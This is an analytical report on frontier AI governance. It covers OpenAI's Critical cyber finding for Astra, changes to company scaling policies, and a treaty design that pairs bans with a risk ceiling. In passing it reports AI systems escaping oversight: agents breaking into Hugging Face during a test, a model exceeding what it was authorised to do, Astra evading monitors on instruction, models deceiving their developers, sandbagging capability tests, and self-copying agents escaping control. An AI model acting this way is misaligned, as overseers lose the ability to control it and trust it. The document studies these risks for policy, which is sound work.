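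OpenAI makes the same distinction between known and novel threats. At its "Critical" level for biology, a model could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat. OpenAI tested Astra for this ability with four prediction tasks, such as ranking how well newly found bat coronaviruses enter the cells of different mammals. Astra scored below the threshold on all four.

Three of those tasks were new. OpenAI set preliminary thresholds for them after internal discussions and a survey of 14 outside experts, and published the thresholds together with Astra's scores. OpenAI says it had begun replacing its older tests before it tested Astra, but outsiders cannot check that it set the thresholds before it saw the results. The choice of thresholds probably mattered little here, because Astra scored far below most of them. On the coronavirus task, it scored at most 0.45 against a threshold of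 0.75.

### GPT-6 Astra and the first "Critical" finding

On 7 August 2026, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, OpenAI (2026) announced that it could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. A model reaches that level if it meets either of two conditions:

- it can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems", and build working attacks on them, without human help
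- it can plan and carry out new kinds of cyberattack on hardened targets when given only a general goal.

OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026) that Astra had crossed the tripwire. Unlike in the earlier cases, the company had watched the model do much of what the tripwire describes. OpenAI's experts gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser and told it to break in. They supervised it for safety but were not allowed to offer ideas. After 29 hours Astra had a working attack, but the experts then found that their copy of the browser lacked some of the usual protections. Astra adapted the attack to the official version in another 12 hours. In a separate test, it took control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user account within 12 hours.

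Other evidence was weaker. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a set of known flaws in a browser component, but it may have seen some of them in training. In one task it failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then recalled a different published flaw and used that. Irregular, an outside security company, found that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges.

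OpenAI therefore had to judge whether success against a browser and an operating system, together with these scores, counted as success against "many" hardened systems. OpenAI decided that it did, although this brought stricter duties and delayed the release.

Astra's safeguards include training to refuse harmful requests, filters that inspect conversations, and a monitor that can stop the model if it appears to be acting without permission. OpenAI at first limited advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that the safeguards might also slow or stop ordinary users' legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to security.

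In tests without the filters, Astra refused 91.5% of prompts designed to extract forbidden help with cyberattacks, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each prompt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker who tried ten would have a 59% chance of getting past the model's refusals at least once. The filters should stop many of those attempts. Four outside companies attacked the complete system and found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for severity. But OpenAI's own searches found new jailbreaks that yielded help with attacks, and the company added protections against them.

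After advice from an internal safety group, OpenAI's leadership concluded that the company's safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. The system card lists several remaining weaknesses. For example, monitors may miss harmful actions or react too late, and Astra can sometimes evade them when testers instruct it to. But OpenAI did not estimate the remaining probability of severe harm.

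### What made OpenAI slow down

In its framework, OpenAI promises to "halt further development" at the Critical level until it has specified adequate safeguards. When SaferAI rated the framework, OpenAI had described its security measures for High models in detail, but not its measures for Critical models. In August 2026, OpenAI paused only the work on Astra that did not meet its new controls. The company was therefore writing the standard and deciding what met it while it had a nearly finished model.

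Some of the slowdown began with an accident in July 2026, when OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cited both this incident and the early evidence about Astra. The company had paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August. OpenAI also wrote that it needed an approach that "extends beyond" its current framework.

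In late September the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, because in internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within what it was authorised to do. The reported problem was the model's behaviour, not a new ability, so no capability tripwire appears to have been involved. An agreement based only on capability tripwires could have allowed the release, since a model can become less obedient without becoming more capable.

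### Rules that changed as they came due

Companies wrote these rules themselves and could change them. In May 2025, shortly before activating its safeguards for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed the security standard they had to meet so that it no longer covered theft by sophisticated insiders. xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds, but the final version of August 2025 left them out. SaferAI notes that Grok 4, released in July, had exceeded the draft thresholds for cyberattacks.

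Anthropic made the largest change in February 2026, with version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Earlier versions committed the company to pausing training if it could not provide the safeguards that a more capable model required. Under the new version, the company would not necessarily pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The new version also separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry.

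Anthropic gave several reasons besides the incentive not to declare a crossing. Tests often could not show whether a model was dangerous, so Anthropic could not use them to make a persuasive case for others to act. Governments had shown little interest in binding rules. A single company might also be unable to provide the strictest safeguards, such as protection against theft by the most capable states. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that stopping its own training would not help anyone while competitors went ahead.

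Chris Painter of METR, which helped develop if-then commitments, warned in the same article that without fixed thresholds, danger could grow gradually without ever setting off an alarm. Others objected that a promise to pause matters only when pausing requires a sacrifice, and that Anthropic withdrew its promise just as that sacrifice was becoming real. Kaplan's argument is strongest if a rival would soon release an equally dangerous model. It is weaker for the risk that Anthropic's own model escapes control or is stolen, since a pause would reduce that risk whatever competitors did.

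Anthropic has replaced the old rule with risk reports, published every three to six months, that cover its safeguards as well as its models' abilities. In principle, these reports are closer to an estimate of residual risk than a tripwire is. But so far Anthropic has described the risk in words such as "very low", which a regulator could not compare with a numerical ceiling.

### What the crossings measured

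In four of the five cases in the table, the developer acted without establishing that the model had the ability. Only Astra's cyber rating rests on a positive finding, and even that finding required judgement. This caution counts in favour of tripwires, because the developers accepted burdensome safeguards on uncertain evidence instead of waiting for proof that might have come only after a disaster.

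These tripwires tracked the limits of the tests more than the risk. A model crossed one when it did so well on the available tests that the developer could no longer show it was safe. Models reach that point sooner on easier tests, so two equally dangerous models could cross the same tripwire a year apart if one developer's tests were harder.

No developer appears to have published a probability of severe harm after safeguards for any of these models, and none published enough for others to calculate one. OpenAI reports how often Astra refuses a forbidden request, but calculating the risk also requires other inputs, such as the number of serious attackers. An inspector applying the hypothetical regime's ceiling could not have told whether any of the five releases was lawful.

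### Old tripwires and the case for revising them

Some critics think developers would have stopped long ago if they had kept to the standards of a few years earlier. They propose "retroactive" if-then commitments, under which a company acts as if it had written its tripwires in, say, 2020. They argue that a reasonable person at that time might have promised to pause if an AI system deceived people or pretended to share its developers' goals. Models have since done these things, or come close. Because nobody knows which safeguards would be enough, the critics want development to pause until safety researchers agree on some and companies have put them in place. They favor a pause even if it is unclear whether a model crossed the imagined line, since the point of a tripwire is to act when a system looks potentially dangerous.

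The argument is right that people get used to each new ability and move the next tripwire further away. But nobody signed the 2020 commitments, and a critic who writes them today already knows what models went on to do. Someone writing in 2020 might also have chosen abilities as tripwires that turned out to be harmless. If a pause can end only when researchers agree, a few dissenters could prolong it indefinitely.

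Defenders of tripwires reply that the first ones were always provisional. When Anthropic published its policy in 2023, it called the commitments an early iteration and expected to correct them. Defenders add that the practice of testing for dangerous abilities and adding matching safeguards has changed how companies behave and influenced laws, while campaigns to slow AI down directly have achieved less. Opponents answer that people spent years refining company policies when they could have pressed governments for liability laws or limits on data centres.

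Whether a revision is justified depends on the reason for it. OpenAI retired one of its biology tests after finding that a label in the test's software gave away how many of the five candidate answers were correct. It disclosed the flaw, which clearly justified retiring the test. Anthropic also published its reasons for version 3.0, but several of them concern the burden of complying and the conduct of competitors. Those reasons are not evidence that the models were less dangerous than Anthropic thought when it promised to pause.

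## Joining the tiers in one international agreement

Developers wrote their own tripwires and could rewrite them when compliance became burdensome. An agreement among states could take away that power. It would have to specify the order in which a regulator applies the bans and the risk ceiling, who may change them, and how inspectors detect a breach.

### Three questions in order

A regulator applying a hybrid limit would ask three questions about each system:

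1. Is the system on the list of prohibitions? If it is, nobody may build or run it, whatever its estimated risk.
2. If it is not on the list, is its residual risk above the ceiling? If so, the developer must add safeguards or withhold the system.
3. If the risk is below the ceiling, is it also as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP)? If not, the developer must add every safeguard whose cost is not grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes.

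The examples below use the ceiling from the invented regime, a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of contributing to an event that kills at least 1,000 people. They apply it to the mean of the experts' estimates. Capability tripwires would replace the second question where the estimates are too poor to use.

Suppose a weather service builds an AI agent to repair the computers at its remote stations. When one computer fails, the agent copies itself to the next without asking anyone. The stations aren't connected to the internet, and analysts put the agent's risk at 1 in 10 million per year. The regulator rejects the agent without considering that estimate, because the list prohibits any system that can copy itself to other computers without human approval.

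A drug company's biology model has none of the abilities on the list. Its mean risk without safeguards is 1 in 50 per year. Its safeguards stop 75% of cases, which leaves a risk of 1 in 200, five times the ceiling. The company has to withhold the model until the safeguards stop at least 95% of cases.

A coding assistant is also off the list, and its mean risk of 1 in 5,000 is below the ceiling. The regulator therefore asks what else the developer could do. Checking the identity of customers who want help with security work would cut the risk to 1 in 20,000. If the event would kill 1,000 people, the number of deaths the checks prevent each year, on average, is:

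1,000 × (1/5,000 − 1/20,000) = 0.15

If the agreement valued preventing a death at $10 million and used a disproportion factor of 10, the developer would have to introduce the checks unless they cost more than $15 million a year. Paying people to review every answer might halve the remaining risk, but that would prevent only 0.025 deaths a year, so the developer could refuse if the reviews cost more than $2.5 million a year. The coding assistant goes on sale with the identity checks but without the reviews.

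By the analysts' figures, the biology model is 50,000 times as dangerous as the repair agent. A better filter would make the model lawful, while no safeguard would do the same for the agent. This looks perverse, and whether it is depends on why the parties banned self-copying. If they refuse to accept the risk at any price, the estimate is irrelevant. If they banned it because nobody understands such systems well enough, the estimate is the very thing they distrust. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the analysts have misunderstood the agent, perhaps because a technician has connected one station to the internet, and that its risk in that case is 1 in 10. The mean is then:

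0.99 × (1/10,000,000) + 0.01 × (1/10) ≈ 1/1,000

This is 10,000 times the analysts' figure and at the ceiling. Nobody can show whether the chance of such a misunderstanding is 1% or 0.01%, and under the ban the regulator doesn't have to decide.

### Who may move a system between tiers

The weather service would probably ask for an exemption. A technical body could judge whether the agent is likely to escape, but it has no mandate to decide how much risk everyone else should bear. An agreement could therefore have the technical body report on the evidence and let the parties vote on the exemption.

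Adding an item to the list of prohibitions and removing one need different procedures. A new danger may need a response before the next conference, so the technical body could impose a provisional ban that lapses after six months unless the parties confirm it. Removing an item could require a large majority, since a mistake might be irreversible.

States would try to use both procedures against their rivals. Lewis (2026), in *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, recalls that in talks on conventional arms China was careful to propose thresholds that covered American weapons but not Chinese ones. Finke cites an estimate that American AI models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. A capability ban set just above the level of the best Chinese models would at first bind only American companies. The technical body would have to publish its reasons and show that it had applied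 the same test to every party's systems.

Better estimates can justify lifting a ban only if the ban rests on ignorance, and even then one good result should not be enough. Finke describes an experiment in which paid testers spent a total of 3,000 hours trying to make a protected model produce harmful output. No tester succeeded on all ten test cases. When the researchers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days.

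The parties could often narrow a ban instead of lifting it. For example, they could permit self-copying on networks that have no outside connection and that inspectors can visit. The weather service could then run its agent, and the ban would still cover every system with a route to the internet. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a similar exception for small quantities of nerve agent used in protective research.

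### Bans in the text, numbers in an annex

Drafters could write the prohibitions into the treaty itself and put the ceiling, the statistic and the test methods in an annex that is easier to amend. Two older treaties work roughly like this.

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 controls chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Two-thirds of the parties, including majorities of both developing and developed countries, can tighten the schedule for phasing out a listed chemical, and the change binds all parties without ratification. Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it.

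Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a single vote against an amendment to the main articles defeats it. The parties can change the lists of chemicals more easily, and in 2019 they added the Novichok nerve agents, the year after an attack with one in the English city of Salisbury. That was the first change to the lists, so an easier procedure does not guarantee quick changes. AI developers may release several generations of models in the time the parties took to add these agents.

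An annex also makes it possible to weaken a ban without changing its wording. If the treaty prohibits self-copying and the annex defines it as completing seven of ten steps in a test, a majority could raise the figure to ten and legalise almost every system the ban had covered. Drafters could prevent this by allowing the easier procedure only for changes that tighten a limit. Changes that loosen a limit, including an increase in the ceiling, would need the same vote as an amendment to the treaty text.

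### Whether "exceptional reasons" can lift a ban

Britain's Health and Safety Executive allows an otherwise intolerable risk for "exceptional reasons", such as a rescue. An AI agreement might need a similar exception. For example, if a hostile program were spreading through hospital computers, a government might want to release a self-copying program to delete it.

An emergency exception could name the system it covers, expire after 30 days and require the consent of three-quarters of the parties. But a vote could take longer than the emergency. If a government could instead act without consent and explain afterward, it could call an ordinary military project an emergency. Inspectors on site from the first day would reduce that danger but not remove it.

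Fear that a rival is about to build a banned system is a worse reason for an exception, because every party can claim it at the same time. A government with evidence against a rival should demand an inspection. If the rival refuses, the government can withdraw from the agreement. Withdrawal is public and the government loses the protection of the rules, whereas a private exception would let it build the banned system while its competitors stayed bound.

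### How a ban ends

Finke surveyed the exit clauses of arms control and environmental treaties, from the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 to the Paris Agreement. None sets a condition for ending the whole treaty once it has achieved its purpose. Most regulate what happens when one state wants to leave early.

Finke therefore compared possible conditions for relaxing a limit on AI. The grades are Finke's own judgements:

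| Condition for relaxing the limit | Captures the real risk | Verifiability | Preserves sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| A fixed date | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A global AI development project exists | Medium | High | Low | Low |
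| Progress in safety research and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Conditions to be written later | Not graded | Not graded | High | Medium |

A period without incidents is easy to verify as a condition for lifting the limit, but anyone who wanted to keep the limit could cause an incident. A quiet period under the limit is also weak evidence of what would happen without it. A fixed end date gives developers a reason to stockpile resources beforehand. Progress in safety research is the condition most closely tied to the risk, but experts have not agreed on how much progress would be enough.

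Finke recommends a five-year agreement, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limit, covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the parties could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. A party could withdraw after extraordinary events by giving four months' notice. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so members would still have time to stay ahead of an outside country that started to build one. If no outside country could develop frontier AI, Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause.

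Withdrawal clauses have a mixed record. The United States used one in 2002 to leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which had limited defences against nuclear missiles. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, and many states still do not accept that it did so legally. A state could also exploit a short notice period by secretly preparing to train a banned system, giving notice and starting four months later.

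Finke designed the plan for a cap on training compute. If that cap ended, developers could train models of any size. Under a hybrid limit, a system that comes off the list still has to meet the ceiling and the ALARP duty. Ending a ban is therefore less dangerous, and cautious governments have less reason to resist it.

The five-year default suits only some bans. A party that wanted a ban to end could reject every proposed condition and then refuse the extension. That risk may be acceptable when a ban exists because the dangers are poorly understood, since it gives the other parties a reason to fund research. For a ban on AI systems that can launch nuclear weapons, the drafters should reverse the default, so that the ban continues unless the parties vote to lift it.

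### When the permitted systems add up

A regulator could answer all three questions correctly for every system and still allow too much risk in total. With 300 independent systems, each at the risk ceiling, the chance of at least one disaster would be about 26% per year.

The agreement would therefore need a register of permitted systems and a ceiling on their combined risk. If that ceiling were 1 in 100 per year, ten systems at the individual ceiling would use it up, and most of them would probably belong to American and Chinese companies. A Brazilian company that applied next would have to wait, even if its system was no more dangerous than the others.

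Some developing countries already suspect this kind of outcome. Renata Dwan of the UN Foundation, who helped negotiate the Global Digital Compact, a UN agreement on digital cooperation, told the podcast host Mark Leon Goldberg that some of them had asked whether "safety" was a way to deny them access to AI. They feared a repeat of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which lets five countries keep nuclear weapons and forbids them to the other parties. To avoid that, the agreement could tighten everyone's limit whenever a new system joined the register. With eleven systems, each would have to stay below 1 in 1,100. Established companies would object to paying for more safeguards because a newcomer had joined, but the rule would remove their advantage from arriving first.

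### Objections to the combination

A regulator can reasonably trust an estimate of 1 in 5,000 for the coding assistant and ignore one of 1 in 10 million for the repair agent. Both come from fallible experts, and the coding assistant's analysts may also have a 1% chance of being badly wrong, but the assistant runs on its developer's computers, so the developer can switch it off. If that keeps its risk to 1 in 100 even when the analysts have misunderstood it, the mean risk rises only from 1 in 5,000 to about 1 in 3,400, still below the ceiling. If the repair agent escaped, there might be no way to switch it off. This argument justifies banning systems whose mistakes nobody can correct, but it also implies that the coding assistant's estimate would deserve little more trust than the repair agent's if the developer published the assistant's weights, because the developer could no longer withdraw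 the model.

A ban may also make everything outside it look approved. Customers may assume that an unlisted system is safe, and developers may build systems that fall just outside the list. Persuasion's *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* argues that tests before release and export controls "fall far short" of the danger, and that only an international prohibition would address it. A lower tier could distract governments from such a ban by making continued development look orderly.

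The approval effect is worse under a ban alone, because a ban places no duties on systems just outside it. But a risk ceiling can also falsely reassure people if developers advertise that their products meet an international safety limit. The agreement could forbid such claims and provide that compliance is no defence when victims sue. It could not satisfy people who believe that any further progress towards superintelligence is too dangerous, because the lower tier permits some of that progress.

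A hybrid limit also has the faults of both its parts. The ban may outlaw a harmless repair agent, and the biology model's developer may still choose experts who give low estimates. The list and the ceiling partly compensate for each other. A model that falls just short of a banned description still has to meet the ceiling, and a developer cannot use a dishonest estimate to exempt a system on the list. These benefits depend on putting the right systems on the list. Governments have so far shown little skill at this, since almost none of the national prohibitions that Schwab and colleagues counted concerns weapons of mass destruction or offensive hacking. If the list reflected public alarm more than uncertainty about the risk, the agreement would have the faults of both tiers and few of the benefits.

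Finally, two tiers give negotiators more to disagree about. They could negotiate the tiers one at a time, much as governments protected the ozone layer in steps. The Vienna Convention of 1985 committed its parties to research without requiring cuts in emissions, and the Montreal Protocol added the cuts two years later. For AI, the parties might first ban a few systems that none of them wants and negotiate the risk ceiling afterwards. But they might never agree on a ceiling, which would leave the lower tier as vague as the EU's requirement that residual risk be "acceptable". To prevent this, the first agreement could include a provisional ceiling that applies from a fixed date unless the parties replace it.

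### What inspectors would have to check

An inspector enforcing the bans mostly checks facts, while one enforcing the ceiling has to judge an argument.

| | Ban on large training runs | Ban on a capability | Risk ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Chips, electricity use, training records | Tests with the safeguards off | Safety case and the data behind it |
| Ways to cheat | Hidden or rented chips, a run split into parts | A model that fails tests on purpose | Compliant experts, missing scenarios |
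| Finding | A quantity of computation | A score with a margin of error | A judgement about an argument |

A training run of 10²⁴ FLOP, the limit in the draft treaty on superintelligence, could be hidden in an ordinary data centre. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second during training, 1,000 chips would complete the run in about 29 days. They would fit in a small part of the data centre, where a satellite could not distinguish them from other equipment. Inspectors would need a register of chips and access to the buildings.

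They would also need to know who is using the chips. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reported that on 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on Chinese access to advanced chips, including those in overseas data centres that rent out computing power. An inspector who counted only the chips inside China would miss the computing power rented overseas.

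Inspectors must rely on capability tests that can raise false alarms or miss systems that have crossed the limit. Lewis gives two warnings from biological weapons control. Earlier negotiators considered restricting breweries, because brewing equipment can also make weapons. In 1998 the United States bombed a pharmaceutical plant in Sudan after satellite images and soil samples had seemed to link it to weapons production. An AI model that can design both vaccines and dangerous protein sequences poses the same problem as brewing equipment. To avoid an error like the one in Sudan, an agreement should require inspectors to visit the site and test the system before anyone punishes its owner.

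A safety case is harder to verify across borders. Two competent inspectors can read the same argument and disagree about whether the experts were independent or the scenarios complete. The case for the biology model would also describe how its safeguards might fail, and the developer would be reluctant to show that to a foreign official. National regulators could judge the safety cases while an international body audited the regulators. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, already audits how well governments supervise aviation. For AI, auditors could check whether a regulator used the agreed statistic, consulted outside experts and repeated a sample of the developer's tests, but they could not guarantee that a lenient regulator had reached the right answer.

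The quality of the evidence should determine the penalty. Proof of an illegal training run could justify sanctions against a state. A disagreement about whether a model's mean risk is 1 in 900 or 1 in 1,100 should lead to more safeguards or a second opinion. Finke assumes that parties could not physically stop one another's AI development, so the main penalty for cheating would be damage to a state's reputation. Some proposals would give each party a digital key to the others' AI infrastructure, which it could withhold to halt their development. Nobody has built such a system, and governments would hesitate to let a rival switch off their data centres.

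### Where governments stood in November 2026

On 21 September 2026 the president of Finland and the prime minister of Norway launched "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models". The first signatories were 22 leaders from 20 countries and the EU, including Australia, Canada, Germany, Kenya and Singapore. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that the United States, China, Britain and France were not among them, and neither were India, Japan and South Korea. By the end of October more than 30 leaders had endorsed the call.

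They asked companies for mandatory pre-release testing and independent evaluation, and asked governments for common standards and shared reports of serious incidents. They also urged UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed", according to Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026). Crossing a threshold would therefore lead to a meeting rather than a halt. The call is not binding, and it does not specify the thresholds or a tolerable level of risk.

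The US government rejected this approach at the UN Security Council, where Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, opposed any centralised international control of AI. In the same debate, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI warned of AI's dangers. The Indian Express' *AI global governance needs China to sign on*, which describes the exchange, proposes a layered regime instead of a single treaty. Countries with frontier laboratories would pass binding laws, and agreed capability thresholds would trigger testing. International verification, based on monitoring computing power, would apply only to the most capable systems. This regime resembles a hybrid limit without the numerical ceiling.

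Trump preferred to deal with China directly. At a summit in Washington in late September, he and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and a channel for reporting AI incidents. China's commerce ministry said the two sides had already held a first dialogue on AI during trade talks that month (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). The White House said the new dialogue would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

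Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, then said the two sides would advance the dialogue in Shenzhen, where Trump and Xi met on 19 November. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* lists sharing good practice for testing advanced models among the dialogue's aims. The presidents discussed AI, but neither government appears to have announced a separate November session of the dialogue. Trump told reporters the day after the meeting that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails", but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of what they would contain or when negotiations would begin.

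The result closest to a prohibition concerns military AI. Bessent said the presidents had agreed that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" the technology makes. In the same interview, he said that "no major military operation" should begin without a person. Under the first wording, an AI system could not order a single drone strike by itself, while under the second it perhaps could. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement released after the talks included the agreement, so the governments have not settled the difference in writing.

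The incident channel has a similar gap, because the United States and China have no shared definition of an AI incident. The Tribune's *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly* (2026) compares the channel with the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, which worked because both sides knew what a nuclear incident looked like. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July, for example, neither government said whether it would have to report such an event to the other, and neither has said so since. Agreeing on a few events that require a telephone call would make the channel more useful, even if they required nothing else.

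### Whether rivals could agree on more

Lewis considers calls for an agreement on AI and biological weapons "disconnected from reality". In his view, governments would first need to share a perception of the threat, as the United States and the Soviet Union did after the Cuban missile crisis. They would also need to agree that the danger requires joint action, and to keep the number of participants small, because each additional one makes agreement harder. He would not begin at the UN or in a forum where companies sit as equals with states.

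Lewis wrote in August that China and Russia seemed unwilling to discuss the risks seriously. That part of the argument is weaker now, because China has since held talks on AI with the United States and Xi said in Shenzhen that AI must always remain under human control. But China and the United States can both endorse human control without giving up any models. The rest of the argument holds up better, because China still seems to believe that it can manage the risk without pausing development, and Trump, according to VOA, opposes "any form of globalist regulation".

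Lewis also doubts that AI changes much about biological weapons, which he calls easy to make but hard to use because they may infect the attacker. This argument may reassure governments that fear an attack by another state. It is less reassuring about a group that does not care whether it survives, and it does not apply to an AI system that escapes control.

Others reject cooperation because they distrust China. Matthew Kroenig argued in Foreign Policy that Washington should push ahead to win the AI race until Beijing can be trusted, according to the summary in Homeland Security News Wire's *WORLD ROUNDUP Trump's Axis of Ignorance*. But the United States and the Soviet Union did not trust each other when they signed the START treaty on nuclear weapons in 1991, so they relied on detailed verification. Distrust is therefore a reason to start with bans that inspectors can check, such as limits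 on training runs. It is a stronger objection to a shared risk ceiling than to such bans, because a false safety case is harder to detect than a false missile count.

A slow, voluntary process could also produce very little. UN experts on cybersecurity first met in 2004 and took until 2015 to produce 11 voluntary norms. The Indian Express concludes that consensus on norms requires the main adversaries to take part, and that such a long process cannot keep pace with AI.

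Governments that cannot wait for Washington and Beijing have one source of leverage in access to their markets. Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr propose that countries such as India, Japan, Brazil and the EU's members admit AI products only after mandatory tests and independent audits. PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026), which summarises their article, says the pair also want these countries to agree on red lines before an AI summit in Geneva in June 2027. Conditions on market access could support much of the lower tier, because companies would have to submit safety cases before selling their products. They would not cover models that companies keep for their own research or that armies build for themselves, and customers could still download open-weight models from abroad.
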